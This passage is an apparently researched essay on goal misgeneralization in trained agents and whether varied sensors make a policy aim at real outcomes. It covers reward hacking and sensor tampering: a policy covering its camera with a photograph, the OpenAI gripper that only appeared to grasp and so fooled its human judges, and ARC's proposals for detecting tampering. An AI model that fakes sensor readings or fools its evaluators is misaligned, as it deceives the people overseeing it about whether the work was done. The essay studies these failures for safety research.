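Under this rule, an agent that chooses A over B in 73 per cent of cases and B over C in 73 per cent should choose A over C in 88 per cent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairings, excluding near ties. Most of the agents had seen only one object at a time or a single fixed distractor, so their training had not required a consistent ranking of all 24 objects.

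Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the earlier result, but the balance depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. Neither a preference for colour nor one for shape is a good general rule for networks, so an engineer would have to test the features actually present.

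Agents kept preferences from earlier training. One trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Agents learned less from the second stage when the two training objects shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red even more but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. By the second stage, the first agent probably already went to the red cross because of its colour, so it had little to gain from learning to value the new shape.

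Brown and Young model this process with what they call latent policy gradients. The model represents each agent by ten numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists its colour and shape, and S is a table, shared by all the agents, of how strongly different features affect learning. If training runs to completion without a distractor, a stage changes w to

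w′ = w + [ (c − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] Sᵀφ

where φ and v describe the training object and c is the value at which learning stops. If the object already has a high value because it is red, c − v is small and w hardly changes. The fitted table also shows how a preference spreads to other objects. For an agent that starts from zero and trains on a red cross, a blue cross gains about 63 per cent of the red cross's value and a red diamond about 29 per cent.

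With 57 shared parameters, the model correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 87.7 per cent of clear cases, or 79.0 per cent when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded. A version that used only the last training stage reached 77.3 per cent on the first measure. Ignoring the order of the stages, but not their content, lowered the result on that measure only from 87.7 to 87.1 per cent, so order affected particular cases but mattered little overall. The model also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents reasonably well when Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage ones.

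These results come from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random seed per agent. Even so, they are a useful warning about inferring an agent's goals from its latest training task. Two agents can both learn to reach a red cross but differ in nearly all their other choices because one was previously trained to reach blue diamonds.

### Features or goals

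A sceptic could say that none of these agents has a goal. The CoinRun agent moves right and jumps when something is in the way. The agent in the key game approaches anything that looks like a key, which would explain why it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory. Brown and Young's results fit this account too, because a network that responded with a fixed strength to each colour and shape would rank objects consistently. Their model is essentially a list of such strengths.

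Shah and colleagues define a goal through behaviour. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the policy performs that task well there without further tuning. The definition does not require an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to pursue it. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the policy is capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training, but behaves there in a way consistent with a different goal.

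The definition suits an engineer who needs to know what a policy will do, but several goals can fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, "move right" and "reach the wall" both fit what the agent did on every ordinary level, and only the test with a permeable wall separated them. The definition is also easy to satisfy, since almost any regular behaviour performs some task well.

Langosco and colleagues try to raise the bar by comparing two explanations of a path x. One supposes that the policy pursues some reward R, and the other that it is a "device", a fixed rule from what it senses to what it does:

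p_goal(x) = Σ p(x | R) η(R)

p_device(x) = Σ p(x | d) η(d)

The sums run over all candidate rewards R and rules d, and η is the probability assigned to each in advance. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are more probable under the first formula. The team tested this on a 20 × 20 grid. The numbers are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

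| Path | Goal | Device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The method sorts the paths as intended, but the researchers built those paths by hand to imitate each kind of policy. They did not apply the calculation to the CoinRun agent, and it soon becomes intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which rules and goals the calculation allows. In this grid, specifying the rule "if the next square is empty, step right" takes one choice among four actions, while specifying a goal takes one choice among about 400 squares, so a straight run to the right would probably count as a device.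 If the same held in CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would be one of the weaker examples of an agent pursuing a goal.

The mouse that went to the empty corner is a stronger example of an agent pursuing the wrong goal. The algorithm that generates its mazes normally leaves only one route between any two squares, so the mouse often has to move away from the corner to reach it. If it only preferred going up and right, it would get stuck in a dead end. The mouse found its way to the same corner through each new maze, so in the behavioural sense it had a goal, but the wrong one. The key game is also some evidence of this, because the agent found its way to keys through new mazes, although its attempts to reach its inventory suggest that the appearance of a key attracted it more than having one.

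This behaviour doesn't reveal whether the mouse's network contains anything that represents the corner, but researchers can look inside the network to find out. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who examined the network of a maze-solving agent and identified circuits that they link to its motivation. The sceptic would find a result of that kind more convincing than another maze test. An engineer deciding whether to deploy the agent would still want to know where it goes when the cheese is not in the corner.

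## Whether varied sensors make a policy aim at outcomes

The game agents learned wrong goals because something else in their levels predicted reward just as well as the intended goal did. Varied sensors might protect a robot from the same mistake. If a simulator randomizes the whole observation channel, it changes the camera positions, the lighting, the sensor delay and which sensors work, while the reward still depends only on whether the block lies within 2 cm of its mark. A rule such as "move until the dark patch covers the bright one" earns reward with some cameras and fails with others, so training weakens it. Only bringing the block to the mark earns reward in every episode.

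The outcome also seems to be the simpler goal for a network to represent. Describing success in pixels would require a separate condition for every camera, lamp and tablecloth, while a network that already computes the block's position needs only one short condition on that position. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give a rule of thumb in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that also favours the outcome. They expect policies, all else equal, to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward.

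The argument is convincing for rules about pixels, but it doesn't rule out other substitutes for the outcome. If the gripper is always over the mark when the block is, changing the camera won't separate the gripper's position from the block's, just as new artwork in CoinRun didn't separate the coin from the end of the level. Engineers can address this by varying the state as well, for example by starting some episodes with the gripper over the mark and the block elsewhere.

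It is harder to rule out that the policy's goal is defined on its own estimate that the block has reached the mark. A policy that can use every camera must have something like this estimate. In training, the estimate correlates with success almost as reliably as the block's true position does, and a goal defined on the estimate is just as simple as one defined on the position.

### Outcomes, readings and estimates

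*Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, illustrates the underlying problem with an agent that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as only a real apricot gets the button pressed, learning to obtain the reward is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate. A more capable agent might fool the observer with easily made fakes, take control of the button, or change how a button press registers as reward.

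A simulator that computes reward from the true state closes some of these loopholes during training, because the policy gets no reward for a fake apricot. But the trained policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, so what it aims at depends on what the network learned in training.

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people care about the actual state of the world, including the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and that being tricked into thinking things are going well does not satisfy them. Their values therefore depend on the true state of latent variables, not on anyone's estimates of them. An AI that learned such values by showing people pictures of possible worlds might learn to keep atrocities out of the news, since people would rate a world lower only if they noticed an atrocity in it.

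Wentworth adds that a latent variable in one person's model of the world may match nothing in another model, or in the world itself. For example, someone may sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. Pushing a block mostly avoids this problem because the simulator stores the block's position as a number, which engineers can use in a reward. But no simulator stores a number for whether a patient is comfortable, so engineers would have to reward some measurement of comfort instead. They would have to choose it before they could randomize any sensors, and the policy would learn whatever earns a good measurement.

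We need an account of how a policy chooses its behaviour before we can say that it aims at an outcome rather than an estimate. Ngo and colleagues say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent built from three learned models. The first infers the current latent state from past observations, the second predicts how an action will change that state, and the third predicts the reward in each state. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and prefers the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

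Suppose two planners of this kind each evaluate a plan to cover the camera with a photograph of a block on the mark. The first predicts that the real block will stay 30 cm away and scores that position, so the plan gets a low score. The second scores what it predicts its own estimate of the position will be once the photograph covers the camera, so the plan gets a high score. In a simulator without photographs, the two planners choose the same actions, however much the cameras vary.

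Most of the robot policies described above are single networks with no separate planner. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how much such policies plan implicitly, though they cite several experiments in which parts of planning emerged without being built in. They also point out that a better model of the world does not correct a wrong goal. If PlaNet's third model were biased, improving the second would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

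### Whether diversity leaves only one aim

*In defense of wrapper minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, argues that the only stable result of training in varied enough environments is an agent that pursues the reward function R itself. The post uses "wrapper mind" for a general problem-solver attached to a fixed goal. It concedes that in a narrow environment, a set of habits may work as well as pursuing R directly, and may be faster. But it argues that if training keeps moving the agent between very different environments, some of them entirely new, an agent that pursues any substitute for R will do badly in some environment, and training will then correct it.

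In the comments below the post, a critic objects that an intelligent agent could care about something that merely correlates with R and still perform perfectly, because it could work out what training rewards and do that for its own reasons. Selecting agents by their results would not distinguish it from an agent that pursues R. The post's author replies that the two would differ only in situations outside training, and that more diverse training leaves fewer of those. The critic answers that such situations are practically unbounded, and that behaviour inside training is compatible with many kinds of behaviour outside it.

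The critic also suspects that the claim is a tautology, because if an agent ends varied training with the wrong goal, a defender can always say the training wasn't varied enough. The author more or less accepts this and says the agent that pursues R results from an idealized process that real training only approximates. The critic doubts that the ideal is achievable. It might take a trillion episodes, while the agent settles on a substitute for R during the first million. Or constant randomization might keep the policy from settling on anything.

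The question of whether new information changes an agent's goals or only its knowledge matters most for sensors. The author thinks every new training scenario gives the agent more information about what R is, and that this information becomes part of its goals. The critic points out that the information could instead add to the agent's knowledge and leave its goals unchanged. In that case, training with a thousand new cameras would teach a policy a great deal about cameras without changing what it aims at.

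Another commenter doubts that a trained network needs to represent the reward. A network that detects round things and moves toward them can earn full reward in every training scenario, so training has nothing left to correct. The author had argued that any such collection of habits fails in at least one environment, but whether that is true depends on what the training environments contain.

By the end, the author accepts a milder claim, that diversity is one pressure toward agents that pursue R and may not be the only one. This claim is easier to defend, and the game experiments support it, since the cheese-seeking mouse relied less on location when the cheese appeared in a larger region. But a training set with a million camera settings is diverse in one sense and may still include no episode in which the block's true position and a good estimate of it call for different actions.

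### When an invariant policy generalizes

Some of the hopes for varied sensors have mathematical support. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations in Goal-conditioned Block MDPs* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) studies a family of environments that share their states, actions and goals but look different. Its observation x(s, b) corresponds to f(s, n) above, where b stands for irrelevant factors such as the background. The policy also receives a goal g, the state it has to reach.

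Two assumptions make the analysis possible. The same action in the same state nearly always has the same result, and every observation identifies the state that produced it. Han and colleagues then bound how far a policy π can fall short of an ideal policy that ignores b, when both run in a new environment:

shortfall ≤ E + λ + δ + D

E measures how far π's actions differ from the ideal policy's in the training environments. λ measures how closely the best policy of the available kind could match the ideal one in both the training and test environments. δ measures how strongly policies of that kind respond to differences among the training environments, and D measures how far the new environment is from the training ones. Varied training environments reduce D, which formalizes the hope that the real world will look like one more variation.

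The bound also explains why variation alone may not be enough, since a policy can treat each training environment separately, as Slaoui and colleagues found with dark and light backgrounds. Han and colleagues therefore look for an encoder Φ, the part of the network that condenses an image, with the property

Φ(x(s, b)) = Φ(x(s′, b′)) if and only if s = s′

They call this perfect alignment. The "if" condition makes the encoder ignore the background, and the "only if" condition prevents it from giving every image the same code. If an encoder has this property in the training environments, δ drops out of the bound. This doesn't guarantee that the encoder will have the property in a new environment, although in their experiments it carried over to a useful degree.

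To train the encoder, the team plays the same sequence of actions in each environment. Because an action has nearly the same result each time, the images at each step should show the same state against different backgrounds. A loss much like the contrastive one in *AnyViewDex* then matches the encodings of these images. About 15 per cent of the data has to come from these repeated sequences. With a simulated Sawyer arm, Han and colleagues report a 50 per cent improvement over earlier methods in unseen environments.

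The policy receives its goal as an input, as the policies controlling OpenAI's robot hands did, so the result isn't evidence about which goal a policy learns from reward.

The assumption that every observation identifies its state also limits the theory to worlds where nobody can fake an observation perfectly. A perfect photograph of a block on the mark, placed in front of the camera, would produce the same observation as a real block on the mark, although the states differ.

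The practical method's reward also relies on this assumption. Han and colleagues compute the reward from images as −‖z(s) − z(g)‖, where z(s) encodes the current image and z(g) encodes an image of the goal. If the arm could hold a picture of the goal in front of its camera, it would earn nearly the maximum reward.

### Capable agents encode how the world works

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about what information a policy must contain. It applies to an agent that receives a goal as an input and can achieve many different goals, including sequences of up to n subgoals. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe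 the state fully.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can recover an approximate model of the environment from its choices. Suppose the agent must use its first action to bet on whether 50 pushes will move a block more than 30 times. A competent agent bets on the likelier outcome. Repeating the bet with other thresholds shows where its choice switches, which reveals roughly how often a push moves the block.

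If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the recovered estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For an event that happens half the time and an agent that handles sequences of 51 subgoals perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.2. Longer sequences lower this limit, so even an unreliable agent must encode a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long goals at all. Very rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with their probability, P.

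Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, a short-sighted agent, which pursues only goals it must attain immediately after its first action, can be optimal without its policy placing any limits on the individual probabilities. Its choices may rank its actions by their chance of success, but they don't show how large any of those chances is.

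The proof requires the agent to observe the full state, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that infers the block's position from a camera. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random. It also weakens the requirement on how many goals the agent must handle. Many of the robot policies described above would still fall outside these results, since their designers trained them for one task or a few.

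The theorems support the part of the proposal about knowledge. A policy that reliably achieves many long goals must encode how the world responds to its actions, including what happens when it covers a camera, if that matters to any of the goals. But an agent could use this knowledge equally well to avoid fakes or to make use of them.

The theorems also cannot identify an agent's aim, because they take the goal as given. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a model of the environment. They note that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments. Varying the sensors would not obviously provide such environments, since new cameras do not change how actions affect the world.

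### A camera that is right 80 per cent of the time

A hypothetical example shows the difference between how a policy uses evidence and what it aims at. A robot must push a block to a mark, and a camera outputs "success" or "failure", which is correct 80 per cent of the time whatever the robot does. The simulator gives a reward of 1 if the block is actually at the mark when the episode ends, and 0 otherwise.

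A policy that stops as soon as the camera shows success will sometimes stop wrongly, because a single reading shows success in 20 per cent of cases when the block is not at the mark. The robot earns nothing when it stops wrongly, so training corrects the policy. If the camera's errors are independent, a policy with memory can take three readings and stop only if all three show success, which reduces wrong stops from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Training with noise therefore teaches the policy to weigh evidence better.

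Now consider a policy that tries to make the camera show success in one last reading, taken after the robot has stopped so that it can't wait for a lucky error. If its plan brings the block to the mark with probability p, the chance that the last reading shows success is

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The expected score rises with p, the probability of real success. The policy ranks a real success, which scores 0.8, above a failure, which scores 0.2. It ranks all other plans exactly as a policy that aims at the real outcome would, so training does not distinguish between the two policies.

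More noise would not help. If the camera is right only 55 per cent of the time, the chance of a success reading is 0.45 + 0.1p, which still rises with p. Random fakes would not help either. If someone put a photograph of success in front of the lens in 30 per cent of episodes, regardless of what the robot did, the chance would be 0.44 + 0.42p. The false cube poses in DeXtreme's training were also random. They made it useful for the policy to rely less on single readings, but the policy had no way to cause a false reading itself.

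A penalty for effort does not necessarily separate the two policies. Suppose pushing the block carries a penalty of 0.7 and raises the chance of a good reading by 0.6. A policy that values success at 1 pushes the block, while one that values a good reading at 1 does not. But a policy that values a good reading at 1.67 makes every choice that the outcome-seeking policy makes, and training could correct the policy that doesn't push by turning it into this one.

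The difference appears when the robot itself can cover the lens with a photograph that always produces a reading of success.

| Plan | Block at the mark | Chance that the last reading shows success |
|---|---|---|
| Push the block to the mark | Always | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | Never | 0.2 |
| Cover the lens | Never | 1.0 |

A policy that aims at the camera's reading covers the lens, even if it could do the task every time, while a policy that aims at the outcome pushes the block. The simulator computes reward from the block's true position, so covering the lens earns nothing, and training penalizes any policy that tries it.

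Random noise therefore tests how a policy uses evidence. To test what the policy aims at, an experimenter has to give it an action that changes the sensor reading without changing the outcome. None of the camera-based systems described above deliberately included such an action in training or testing.

A policy can pass such a test without aiming at the outcome. It may never discover the photograph, so the experimenter should first establish that the policy can cover the lens, perhaps by making that a separate task. The policy may also have learned only to leave the lens alone, or it may aim at the reading of a second sensor that it cannot reach.

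Arbital's proposed experiment requires that the agent be able, at some stage, to interfere with every sensor. If any one sensor stays perfectly tied to the goal, an agent that seems to pursue the goal may only be optimizing that sensor's reading. A result that depended on a tamper-proof sensor also would not hold for a sufficiently capable agent, which could put a screen in front of any sensor.

The experiment begins with an agent whose outputs are restricted, for example to values between 0 and 0.5, and within that range only a real apricot produces reward. The experimenters then widen the range in stages, which gives the agent easier ways to obtain reward without an apricot. During the first few stages, an extra signal marks each such reward as fake. The experimenters then switch the signal off, widen the range again and observe whether the agent still pursues apricots. To pass, the agent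 must also get better at producing apricots as its options grow, so it can't pass by simply freezing its learning.

Arbital describes the experiment as untested, and on the same page the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questions what success would establish. The agent might learn to avoid interfering with the sensors itself without learning to care about apricots. If somebody else then began tampering with the reward button, he would expect a method that had really directed the agent at the cause of its sensations to work better. This suggests a further test for the robot, in which another person covers the lens and the experimenter sees whether the robot uncovers it or looks for the block by other means.

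### The gripper that only seemed to grasp

The result is different when the reward itself depends on a camera. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, developed with DeepMind, in which people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the intended behaviour. The system fitted a reward function to their choices and trained an agent to maximize it. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

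In the gripper case, the reward followed the reading. Had it done so in the constructed example, covering the lens would have earned 1, compared with 0.8 for real success, and training would have taught the robot to cover it. The gripper case is therefore no evidence that training on a correct reward makes a policy aim at appearances. Ngo and colleagues treat it as reward misspecification, where the reward departs from what the designers wanted, and not as goal misgeneralization.

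OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges see depth. Showing the judges several viewpoints would probably have worked too, because when the gripper hides the object from one angle, the gap between them is visible from another. Varying the judges' camera makes the reward more accurate, while varying the policy's own camera would have left the judges just as easy to fool.

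Computing the reward from the true simulator state avoids the gripper's problem, but the goal of making the recorded reward high fits all such training as well as the goal of moving the block does. A policy with this goal would push the block and leave the lens alone, since covering it earns nothing. Ngo and colleagues note that a policy can learn goals about the feedback mechanism even when the reward is correctly specified, because changing the recorded reward directly scores well under any reward function. Training cannot penalize such a change if it uses the altered record.

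### Telling real readings from faked ones by their cause

If training can't include every possible fake, it would help to recognize a new one from what happens inside the network. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, examines this possibility. It describes a model that predicts what the sensors will show after each possible action, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted readings look good. In training, the model predicts coherent readings on the basis that the sensors reflect a coherent world, whereas readings after tampering would be coherent because someone designed them to look that way. Different mechanisms inside the model should produce the two predictions, and a program that detected the difference could reject plans that depend on tampering.

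This approach would only require that a fake's predicted success have a different cause from the successes in training, so it would not need any examples of fakes. ARC hopes to define "distinct mechanisms" precisely, then prove that a program can always tell them apart efficiently and that tampering always counts as a distinct mechanism.

The main obstacle is an analogy from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and asking whether

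aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

that is, whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails after a few tries. But a few composite numbers, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor, all divide 560. Primes and Carmichael numbers thus get the same result for different reasons.

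Someone who tried the Fermat test on random numbers would hardly ever meet a Carmichael number, a composite that passes the test, and might conclude that the test detects primes. But if they searched for a number that passes and also has a property rare among primes but common among composites, they might find a Carmichael number. Similarly, a model might learn a concept of success that works under every randomized camera, but a planner searching for actions with good predicted readings might find a rare action that produces those readings without succeeding.

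The Rabin–Miller test is a better test for primes because it also checks square roots of 1. For a prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and 67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is an extra square root of 1, and 561 can't be prime. But nothing in the Fermat test suggests this improvement. Mathematicians knew the weaker test long before anyone found the stronger one, and training might likewise produce a way to predict readings without producing a way to tell their causes apart.

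ARC knows of no clear case in which two distinct mechanisms cannot be distinguished efficiently. It treats this as only weak evidence that they always can be, partly because "distinct mechanisms" still lacks a precise definition, so nobody can search properly for counterexamples. The post's author puts the chance at about 20 per cent that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, other approaches suffer too, because neither training a model to answer questions honestly nor inspecting its activations would help if no efficient procedure could find the answer.

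One of several fallbacks ARC discusses is to add so many redundant sensors that tampering becomes harder than the task. This seems feasible for a robot with one block and six cameras, but ARC worries about relying on it for very capable systems, which might alter the stored data after the sensors had recorded it correctly. A less demanding option is to make tampering too hard to happen by accident, then try to detect when a system selects actions in order to tamper. However, a system might propose successful plans without itself distinguishing those that tamper from those that don't.

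The remaining option is to check that the model represents the situation in enough detail to distinguish its own tampering from real success. ARC suspects that the analogy with primes may fail here, because being prime has little internal structure, while physical situations have many connected parts. Unlike a photograph of a block, a real block on a mark casts a shadow, hides what is behind it and resists a push. A model that predicted all of these consequences would have to represent the block and the photograph differently, and an experimenter could look for that difference in its activations.
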